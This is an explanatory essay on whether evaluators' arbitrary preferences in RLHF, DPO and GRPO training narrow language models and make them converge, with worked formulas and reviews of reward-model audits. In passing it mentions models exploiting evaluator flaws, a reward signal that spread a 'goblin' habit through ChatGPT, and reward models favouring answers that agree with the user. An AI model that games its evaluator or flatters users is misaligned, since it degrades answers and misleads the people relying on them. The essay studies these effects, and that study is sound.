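# Do evaluators' arbitrary preferences among good answers make AI models alike in style and opinion?

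## How evaluators shape a language model, and what the claim says

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it has learned from examples. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude go through several rounds of training before release. In the later rounds, the model answers requests, an evaluator scores or ranks the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator may be a group of human raters, a program that predicts the raters' choices, or a second language model.

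Training with evaluators does improve answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that raters preferred the answers of a small version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those of GPT-3, an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. The doubt is about requests with many good answers. Evaluators rank those answers too, and training may turn their ranking into a habit, so that the model keeps giving one image, layout or point of view when it could have offered dozens. If evaluators at different companies have similar preferences, their models may come to favour the same answers.

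### One request, three stages of training

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". This prompt has no single correct answer, since time can be a river, a thief, a weaver or a landlord. Here, "acceptable answers" means answers to one prompt that people judge about equally good, even if individual readers have favourites among them.

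The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, whether or not the continuation answers a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. Given the request for a metaphor, a base model might write one, or it might write the next exercise on the worksheet. Its output varies a great deal, partly because much of it is not an answer.

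The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained the model on their example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some sent in by users of its earlier models and some written by the contractors. Recipes have since grown, and Tülu 3, a fully open recipe described by Lambert, uses about a million examples in its SFT stage, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. After SFT, the model reliably replies with a metaphor when asked for one. The probability it gives each metaphor depends on the pretraining text and the examples.

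In the next stage, preference optimization, developers train the model on rankings or scores of whole answers, so it learns which of two answers is better and what to avoid. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. In mathematics or programming, a developer can often replace the evaluator's taste with an automatic check of the result, but no such check exists for a metaphor.

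### How choices become scores

Raters find it easier to compare answers than to grade them. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. From those pairs the developer builds a reward model, usually by taking a language model and adding a small output layer that gives one number, r, for any answer. The standard way of connecting these numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry rule:

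P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. That quantity is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Training on a labelled pair therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

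Suppose a hundred raters compare a river metaphor with a thief metaphor and split evenly. If all hundred judgments went into the data, they would cancel out, and the best-fitting gap between the two would be zero. But Jiang and colleagues note that existing datasets typically hold only a few labels per item, three in one prominent case, and three forced choices cannot split evenly. Developers also discard near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the makers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs with similar responses, and the makers of Qwen2, who kept only the answers that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. Such data contain no examples that would teach a model that two answers are equally good.

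Even with better data, an exact tie would be a coincidence, because the reward model computes a number with many decimal places from the particular words of each answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry rule favours one answer unless the two numbers are identical. Statisticians had alternatives by 1970, such as the Rao–Kupper model, in which a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive. The choice of rule seems to matter in practice. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that standard Bradley–Terry training often puts sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos, while a version with an explicit tie option brings those gaps close to zero. Text reward models may not behave the same way, although they use the same formula.

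The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that scored well. To stop the language model from producing nonsense that scores highly, the developer subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities depart from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy from the start of this stage. A number β sets the strength of the penalty, and therefore how far a small difference in score can move the model.

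*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry rule. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The evaluator in DPO is whoever or whatever labelled the pairs.

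The evaluator is often a language-model judge. The developer gives it instructions, the request and two answers, and it returns a verdict. Lambert reprints an influential set of such instructions, which tells the judge to disregard the length and order of the answers and allows it to declare a tie. Even so, the judge may not declare a tie where people would.

### What counts as a quirk

An evaluator quirk is a consistent difference in score between acceptable answers that people's judgments of quality don't explain. For example, a reward model would have a quirk if it scored river metaphors above thief metaphors across many requests, while people who saw the same pairs were evenly split.

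OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what looks like an arbitrary preference in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, this signal unintentionally gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI gives no human ratings of the paired answers, so the judgment that they were equally good rests on common sense.

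Three other things can produce the same pattern of scores. The obvious one is a real difference in quality, since an evaluator should score a fresh metaphor above a garbled one. Ruling this out takes many human ratings of each answer, because people disagree. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open requests.

A taste that most people share is harder to tell apart from a quirk. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, such as list formatting or jargon. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. Both the reward models and the people favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and on vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. By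 this test, people largely share the reward models' liking for lists but not their liking for jargon. A shared taste can make models alike just as a quirk can, but training it away would give users answers they like less.

The remaining possible cause is random noise in the scoring. In the early experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where labelers picked the best of four continuations, the researchers' own picks matched those of the hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random errors cancel out over enough comparisons. A finished reward model, however, always gives the same text the same score, so a chance error in the labels can become a lasting difference between its scores for two particular metaphors. Such errors could narrow the range of one company's model, but they could hardly make two companies' models alike, because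 separate groups of raters make different errors.

### The claim in four links

The argument that evaluators make models uniform is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. Evaluators rank equals. The reward model scores the river above the thief, although people rate them about the same.
2. Training magnifies the ranking. A modest gap in score becomes a large gap in probability.
3. The model narrows. Asked fifty times, it writes about a river nearly every time.
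4. Different evaluators share the quirk. Other companies' evaluators lean towards rivers too, so their models converge on rivers.

Jiang and colleagues make the first half of this claim when they write that current reward models assign diverging scores to answers of comparable quality, "causing downstream models to overvalue one response". They measured existing evaluators' scores and existing models' answers, but did not train a model against an evaluator to test whether the scores shaped the answers. They leave the cause of the sameness to future research.

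The goblin episode comes closer to demonstrating the early links. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". As the word became more common under that personality during training, it also became more common without it, in nearly the same proportion. Rewards that applied in one narrow setting changed the model's behaviour outside it. However, the episode involves a single company, and using a word more often is very different from having only one answer.

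One plausible reason evaluators might share preferences is that they were trained on the same data. All four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had learned from the same collection of preference data, which also underlies many of the best open reward models, so a skew in that collection can affect all of them. Evaluators at companies that gather their own data privately would have to come to share preferences in some other way, such as through similar instructions to raters or the use of judge models from the same few families.

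Narrowing within a model does not imply convergence across models. If one company's model always wrote about rivers and another's always wrote about thieves, each would have narrowed completely, yet the two would have nothing in common. A user of one model would notice the repetition but would have to compare both models to see that they still differed. The published evidence on the time metaphor concerns both narrowing and convergence. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers across their 25 models, one around the river and one around the weaver, whereas *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) finds one dominant image and many rarer ones in the same answers.

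Style and opinion also need separate evidence. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) observe in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that a model might vary its text a good deal while dropping whole viewpoints, or look repetitive while keeping the stances that matter. Repeating a style, such as always choosing the metaphor of a river over a thief or bullet points over paragraphs, makes the writing less fresh. Always giving the same side of a moral or political dispute is more serious. "Equally good" also has a different meaning in such disputes, because two answers can get the same average rating when raters split into two camps that each find the other's answer wrong. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

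### Rival explanations

Pretraining text alone may explain why finished models are alike, so their similarity does not by itself show that evaluators caused it. Developers draw on much the same web text, and the river is a very old metaphor for time, so it may already be the likeliest continuation for every base model. Preference optimization would then inherit that tendency from pretraining.

The SFT data are another possible cause. Karouzos and colleagues tracked the Olmo 3 family of open models through training and found that one branch lost most of its variety in meaning during SFT, before preference optimization began. That branch was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

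Those two teachers also illustrate a third explanation, training on other models' output. When several developers take their examples from the same few strong models, their own models will resemble those teachers and one another, whatever their evaluators reward. Evaluators' quirks, by contrast, would make models alike across companies only if evaluators at different companies shared the same quirks.

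Some of the lost variety may not have been worth keeping. A base model's continuations of the metaphor request include worksheets and gibberish, which any decent training removes. The main hypothesis of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) is that answers lose only information that was not useful during this training. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the variety lost by removing errors from the variety lost by narrowing among correct answers, and the proportions differed greatly from task to task. Metaphors have no answer key, so separating the two depends on human judgment again.

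These explanations can operate together, and one can contribute to another. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, a later model that never launched with the "Nerdy" personality. The habit had entered those examples through text from earlier models. An investigator who looked only at the training stages of GPT-5.5 might have blamed SFT for a habit that an evaluator had started. If a second company had trained on that text, its model could have picked up the habit even if its own evaluator didn't favour it. Separating these causes takes an experiment that holds the pretraining and SFT data fixed and changes only the evaluator, because comparing finished models can't show where a habit began.

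## What theory says about small differences in score

Theory is most directly relevant to the claim that training magnifies the evaluator's ranking. Given the scores, the reference model and β, preference optimization has a single best outcome, which a short formula describes. The formula shows how strongly a perfectly executed training run would magnify a small evaluator quirk. It also shows that a model's answers can become less varied even when its evaluator has no quirk.

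### The best possible outcome of training

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and R(y) the evaluator's score. The developer wants a high average score and a small departure from the reference model, so the algorithm tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

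The sums run over every possible answer, and the logarithms are natural. The sum after β is the KL divergence between the two models. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models and positive otherwise.

The solution is several years old, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set out a short proof. Since R(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

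J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β))].

The quantities π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective J then becomes −β times the KL divergence of π from π*, plus β·log Z. Z does not depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the model matches π* exactly.

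*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference. The reference model supplies the prior, which is the probability of each answer before any feedback, and the scores are evidence that changes those probabilities. A small β means treating the scores as very strong evidence.

Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one compares two of them. What remains is the ratio rule:

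log[π*(y1) / π*(y2)] = log[π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2)] + (R(y1) − R(y2)) / β.

The trained model's log-odds between two answers equal the reference model's log-odds plus the score gap divided by β. Because these are logarithms, adding to the gap multiplies the odds.

### What a small gap does

GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of a 0.1 difference in score between two answers when β = 0.001, a setting they describe as commonly used. The difference divided by β is 100, and e^100 is about 10^43. If the two answers were equally likely under the reference model, the optimal model would produce the higher-scoring one about 10^43 times as often, so the other would practically never appear.

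Gentler settings also have a large effect. Suppose the river, the thief and the weaver are equally good metaphors for time and equally likely under the reference model, and the evaluator scores them 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. The optimal model then uses them this often:

| β | River (1.00) | Thief (0.95) | Weaver (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

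At β = 0.1 a user would notice a leaning towards rivers. At β = 0.01 a user who asked 100 times would probably get the river at least 98 times.

The value of β means little by itself, because the rule depends only on the gap in score divided by β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so training with a β of 0.01 at one company may favor higher-scoring answers less strongly than training with a β of 0.1 at another.

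The Bradley–Terry rule gives score gaps a natural scale, because it defines a gap as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Combined, the two rules make the optimal model's odds equal to the reference model's odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With equal starting odds, the model would copy the raters' split at β = 1. A 51–49 split would become about 60–40 in the model's answers at β = 0.1, and about 98–2 at β = 0.01. If two raters out of three preferred the river and the reward model's scores matched that vote exactly, the odds at β = 0.1 would be 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, and its scores would rarely match three votes so closely. Still, a small error in a score is enough to produce a strong habit in the model.

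*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that the KL penalty rewards a model both for choosing answers to which the reference model gives high probability and for spreading its own probability over many answers. β controls both rewards, so a developer who lowers it to let the model learn from the evaluator and move further from the reference model also weakens the incentive for variety. The paper proves that when groups of people disagree about which answer is better, standard reinforcement learning and DPO amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. One way to keep several good answers likely is to train with a separate setting for each reward.

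The ratio rule also bears on the rival explanation that the sameness comes from pretraining. If the reference model finds the river ten times as likely as the thief, an evaluator has to score the thief 0.23 higher to make the two equally likely at β = 0.1, but only 0.023 higher at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two high-scoring regions, scored 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model favoured the lower-scoring one. The rule predicted that the favourite would change at a β of about 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. Even slight quirks in an evaluator can therefore replace the favourites a model got from pretraining when the penalty is weak, but those favourites survive when it is strong.

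### Independent and shared quirks

The same arithmetic shows how much narrowing and convergence can differ. Suppose two developers each train a model on the metaphor prompt with β = 0.01, and all three metaphors are equally good and equally likely at the start. Before this training, two answers use the same metaphor a third of the time, whether both come from one model or one comes from each.

If each developer's evaluator instead ranks the metaphors in its own random order, with the same gaps of 0.05, each model repeats itself 98.7% of the time after training. The two evaluators have only a one-in-three chance of sharing a favourite, so averaged over many such prompts, the two models still match a third of the time, exactly as they did before. Independent quirks in the evaluators therefore make each model far less varied but don't make the models more alike.

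If the two evaluators share one ranking, they always have the same favourite, and the models match 98.7% of the time. The difference between shared and independent quirks grows with the number of developers. Five developers with independent quirks would all have the same favourite on about one prompt in 81, while five with a shared quirk would have the same favourite on every prompt.

Real evaluators probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose two evaluators score pairs of equally good answers, and each evaluator's score gap varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve centred on zero. If their gaps have a correlation of 0.5, they would prefer the same answer on two-thirds of prompts, compared with half by chance. With a small β, models trained on their respective scores would, on most prompts, either match almost always or almost never. Only audits of what evaluators prefer can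 show how large the correlation actually is.

### Exact ties and perfect evaluators

If two answers get exactly the same score, the last term of the ratio rule is zero and the reference model's odds between them don't change. A metaphor that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of β. An evaluator without quirks, which scores equally good answers equally, would therefore preserve the reference model's variety among those answers but not add to it.

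Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model trained with the standard KL penalty will, in general, give answers in the same proportions in which people prefer them only if β = 1 and the reference model assigns all the answers equal probability. No real language model meets the second condition. The mismatch remains even if the reward model captures people's preferences exactly.

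For example, suppose 70% of people prefer the thief metaphor to the river, but the reference model uses the thief 1% of the time and the river 99%. With a perfect reward model, the trained model would use the thief about 2% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A β near 0.16 would reproduce the 70–30 split for this pair, but other pairs would need other values, and a developer normally sets one β for all of them.

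Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores a minority preference, "preference collapse". To test whether this could happen in practice, they generated two random answers to each prompt using two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models' odds between the two answers were very often close to all or nothing, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. This fits the theory, but part of the imbalance may come from length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one. A model can also express one idea in many different sentences, so lopsided odds between two texts need not mean that the odds between their ideas are as lopsided.

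Some obvious fixes do not remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues show that it remains when the KL divergence is replaced with other standard measures of distance. Stopping training early only reduces it, because the training target is still skewed. More preference data would not help either, according to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, because these effects come from the optimum itself, not from errors in estimating it.

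SFT has a different optimum, where the model imitates its examples perfectly and so has exactly as much variety as they do. SFT can still narrow a model if the examples lack variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that when data is limited, SFT can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset.

### A preference for the familiar

The worked examples so far used arbitrary quirks, which should differ between developers. Typicality bias may be a quirk that many developers share. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They cite well-known findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easy-to-read text to be more truthful and of higher quality. A base model's probabilities are a convenient measure of familiarity because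 the model learned them from an enormous amount of human writing.

The bias enters the mathematics as an extra term in the score:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y).

Here R_true is the quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(R_true(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so all that training does is raise the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. This makes likely answers likelier and rare ones rarer. If the reference model gives the river, thief and weaver metaphors 50%, 30% and 20%, and α/β is 4, the exponent is 5 and the trained model gives them about 92%, 7% and 1%.

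Typicality bias never changes which answer comes first, because it strengthens the favourite the model already has from pretraining. Pretraining alone would leave the split at 50–30–20, while typicality bias would concentrate the answers further.

This kind of bias can make different companies' models converge even if the companies don't copy each other and their evaluators have no contact. The companies train on much the same web text, so their base models give high probability to similar answers, and their raters share the human liking for the familiar. Suppose a second developer's reference model gives the three metaphors probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. Before preference optimization, this model and the first developer's would choose the same metaphor 37% of the time. After both are trained with α/β = 4, they would do so about 72% of the time, even though neither evaluator prefers rivers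 as such.

Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and tested whether a base model's probabilities predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was more typical than the other by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being judged more helpful. Going from one standard deviation less typical to one more typical raised an answer's chance of being judged more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

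These values of α cannot be put directly into the exponent 1 + α/β, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a token is one of the small pieces of text in which a model writes). For a 100-token answer, the two differ by a factor of 100. The odds of 1.42 are easier to convert, and correspond to a score gap of about 0.35. If a reward model copied this tendency exactly, then at β = 0.1 the ratio rule would multiply the model's odds by 1.42^10, or about 33, so a mild human preference would be enough to dominate the model's choice between equally good answers.

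The main doubt about this measurement is whether the paired answers were equally good. Two answers can be equally correct even if one is clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable response to quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, sampling 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the result may only reflect better answers being more typical.

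The lowest rates, about 52% to 56%, came from human comparisons of summaries. UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, had rates of 58% to 60%. Language-model judges can apparently favour typical text at least as much as people do, which would matter for developers who have replaced human raters with them.

### Effects that arise during training

The ratio rule describes the end of a perfect training run. The training process can narrow the model's answers further, and one experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that it does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random whole number that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. By the ratio rule, the model should have kept its original odds between 1 and 2. But in all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of values of β and several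 random starts, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the model had favored before training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. An algorithm that learns by sampling sees common answers more often than rare ones, so common answers receive more of the updates. Let p_i be the current probability of answer i, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its score minus the model's current average score. For a simplified model that chooses among a fixed list of answers, they prove that

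d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where t is training time. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the likelier one pulls further ahead, which makes its next update larger still.

Suppose a model uses the river metaphor 40% of the time, the thief metaphor 20% and a useless reply 40%. Each metaphor scores 1 and the useless reply scores 0. Both metaphors score above average, so both become more likely at first, but the river's probability grows faster. In a numerical solution of the equation, the river metaphor starts out twice as likely as the thief metaphor and is about eight times as likely by the time the useless reply has fallen to 1%. The drift then slows because nearly every answer earns the same score, so the advantages shrink towards zero. The useless reply causes the drift by pulling the average below the metaphors' score. If all the answers had scored the same from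 the start, there would have been no drift.

The number of ways to reach an answer matters too. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which 35 paths led to one goal and 7 paths led to another, with equal rewards at both. The standard algorithm found both goals early in training but ended up sending nearly every attempt to the goal with 35 paths. By analogy, an idea that a model can phrase in many ways could crowd out an equally good idea with fewer phrasings.

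The theorem covers only an objective without a KL penalty, although the paper describes collapse as unavoidable for as long as average reward is the objective. With a penalty, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between tied answers, and the penalty pulls the model back towards those odds, against the pull towards the more common answer. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, the penalty was evidently too weak, or training was too noisy, to preserve both answers. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps and a separate parameter for each answer, whereas a language model's answers share words and parameters.

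The grid experiment used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which can amplify small differences in score. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Their average is 0.7015 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the normalized scores are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four answers with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 would get the same normalized scores. GRPO therefore trains the model to favor the best answer over the worst as strongly when their scores differ by 0.003 as when they differ by 0.9.

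In the ratio rule, dividing the scores by a tiny standard deviation is like multiplying β by that standard deviation. At β = 0.1, a raw gap of 0.003 would change the odds by only 3%. Normalization widens the gap to 2.68. If the group's spread stayed the same throughout training, the optimum would then favour the top answer by hundreds of billions to one.

The stretching is strongest when all the answers in the group are about equally good. If a garbled answer scoring 0.2 replaces the one that scored 0.700, the three good answers get normalized scores of 0.573, 0.577 and 0.582, and the differences between them almost vanish. Early in training, when bad answers are common, GRPO mostly teaches the model to avoid them. Later, when most groups contain only good answers, much of the remaining signal comes from the evaluator's small preferences. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, which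 avoids the stretching.

### How far real training goes

Most of these results describe optima, and real training stops well short of them. Developers run a limited number of steps and often stop when quality levels off or the model starts to exploit flaws in the evaluator. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary user requests with a reward model as the evaluator, which is much closer to practice than their numbers experiment. On a test set of creative prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with a similar algorithm. Both changes are smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while variety in wording increased. Nothing like odds of 10^43 appeared. The formula's extreme predictions therefore need not come true, though a short run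 on a small model can't show what a company's full training does.

Some training recipes leave out the KL penalty, especially for tasks with checkable answers. In the theory, this means β = 0, and the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51% of raters prefer one answer, and the optimal model without a penalty would give that answer every time, ignoring the preference of the other 49%. If the top scores tie exactly, every mixture of the tied answers is equally good under the objective, and the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe can decide the outcome. How far a model narrows without a penalty therefore depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

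*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that released models with instruction training gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompt asked for a uniform choice. On some prompts the gap in log-odds exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. By the ratio rule, a score gap of 0.14 at β = 0.01 would be enough to create such odds from an even start. But the paper links the failure to post-training aimed at following instructions, which can include SFT, and SFT on narrow examples could produce the same odds without any evaluator.

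## Audits of what evaluators prefer in wording and format

The ratio rule has an effect only when answers get different scores. Researchers run audits to find out whether evaluators give different scores to answers that people rate about the same. In an audit, they collect an evaluator's scores for answers whose quality they have measured or held fixed. Companies rarely release the evaluators behind their leading models, so the audits mostly cover reward models that anyone can download and general-purpose models used as judges.

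### Scores compared with 25 raters

Jiang and colleagues based their audit on 50 open-ended requests. People scored 15 answers to each request from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers per request. Twenty-five people judged each item, producing 18,750 quality ratings and 12,500 pairwise choices. The researchers then scored the same answers with six reward models from the top of a public leaderboard, four language-model judges and 56 language models. Each of the 56 language models' scores was the probability the model assigned to the answer's text.

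Jiang and colleagues correlated these scores with the average human ratings for all the answers, then separately for answers of similar quality and for answers on which the raters disagreed most. All three kinds of evaluator agreed less with people on these subsets. The researchers conclude that evaluators are poorly calibrated when several answers are about equally good.

The drop alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a correlation depends on how widely the answers differ as well as on how accurate the evaluator is. Suppose an evaluator's score is the average human rating plus a random error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s and the errors a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

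r = s / √(s² + e²).

Removing the best and worst answers narrows the spread in quality but leaves the evaluator's errors the same size, so its correlation with the ratings falls. To select answers of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues dropped those whose ratings lay far outside the middle half. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their strictest cut-off keeps the middle 82% of answers and reduces the spread by 31%. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 on the full set would then have one of 0.37 on the subset without being any less accurate. The middle 82% of answers also still differ a good deal in quality, so few of them are ties.

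The disputed answers raise the same problem. Ratings on a five-point scale disagree most when they spread evenly from 1 to 5, and their average is then exactly 3. The most disputed answers therefore have similar averages, so there is little variation for the evaluator's scores to match. The smallest of these subsets had 15 answers, 2% of the 750. A correlation of 0.3 among 15 answers is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.70. The averages are also noisy. If individual ratings of an answer scatter by about one point, the average of 25 will typically be off by 0.2. If real quality varies by no more than that, even a perfect evaluator would reach a correlation of only about 0.71.

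Researchers could test whether evaluators favour one of two equally good answers by comparing the evaluators' score gaps on pairs where the 25 votes split almost evenly with their gaps on pairs where people had a clear favourite. They could then look for a feature of the wording that predicts which answer scores higher, since a quirk would favour that feature consistently and noise would not. Comparing the six reward models would test whether they share quirks. If their quirks were independent, all six would favour the same answer on only about 3% of tied pairs. Researchers would have to pool many pairs, because a single 13–12 vote is compatible with anything from a third to 70% of people preferring the first answer.

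### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed in a feature they chose. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original, so any traces of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both.

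On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human raters on 39.4% of pairs. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

Only three people voted on each pair, so some of the conflict may come from noise. If 70% of people prefer one version of an answer, two panels of three will reach opposite verdicts about 34% of the time. Agreement among the raters was also low. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. On that scale, three people choosing between two answers by tossing coins would average 75%. The raters averaged 71.9% on length, 74.1% on agreement with the user and 77.3% on jargon. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but there the three raters were the researchers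 themselves.

The overall rates are more trustworthy than the verdicts on individual pairs, because random votes tend to cancel out over about 90 pairs. The differences of about 26 points for length and jargon are too large to be sampling error. But people did not regard the jargon pairs as ties, since they preferred the plain version about four times in five. A reward model that scores the jargon higher is wrong about quality, and training on its scores would make answers worse as well as more alike. People split most evenly on agreement with the user, choosing the more agreeable version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, so they showed no strong lean on the feature where the pairs came closest to being ties.

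Reward models trained on preference data can favour needless jargon even if people dislike it. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 labelled pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models were trained. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, the answer with more technical terms may also be the better-informed one, so a reward model can learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality. It can then favour jargon in rewritten pairs too, where the added terms bring no extra knowledge.

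The researchers also measured how the difference in each feature between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models, which tended to choose the answer with more of a feature, and −0.12 for people, who slightly tended to choose the one with less.

The researchers added counterexamples to the training data to repair the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the other answer labeled as preferred. With 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature, the average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Conflict clearly fell for vagueness, by about 23 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 36), and for jargon, by 17 (3 to 31). The changes were within the margin of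 error for length, lists and agreement with the user.

### Newer reward models

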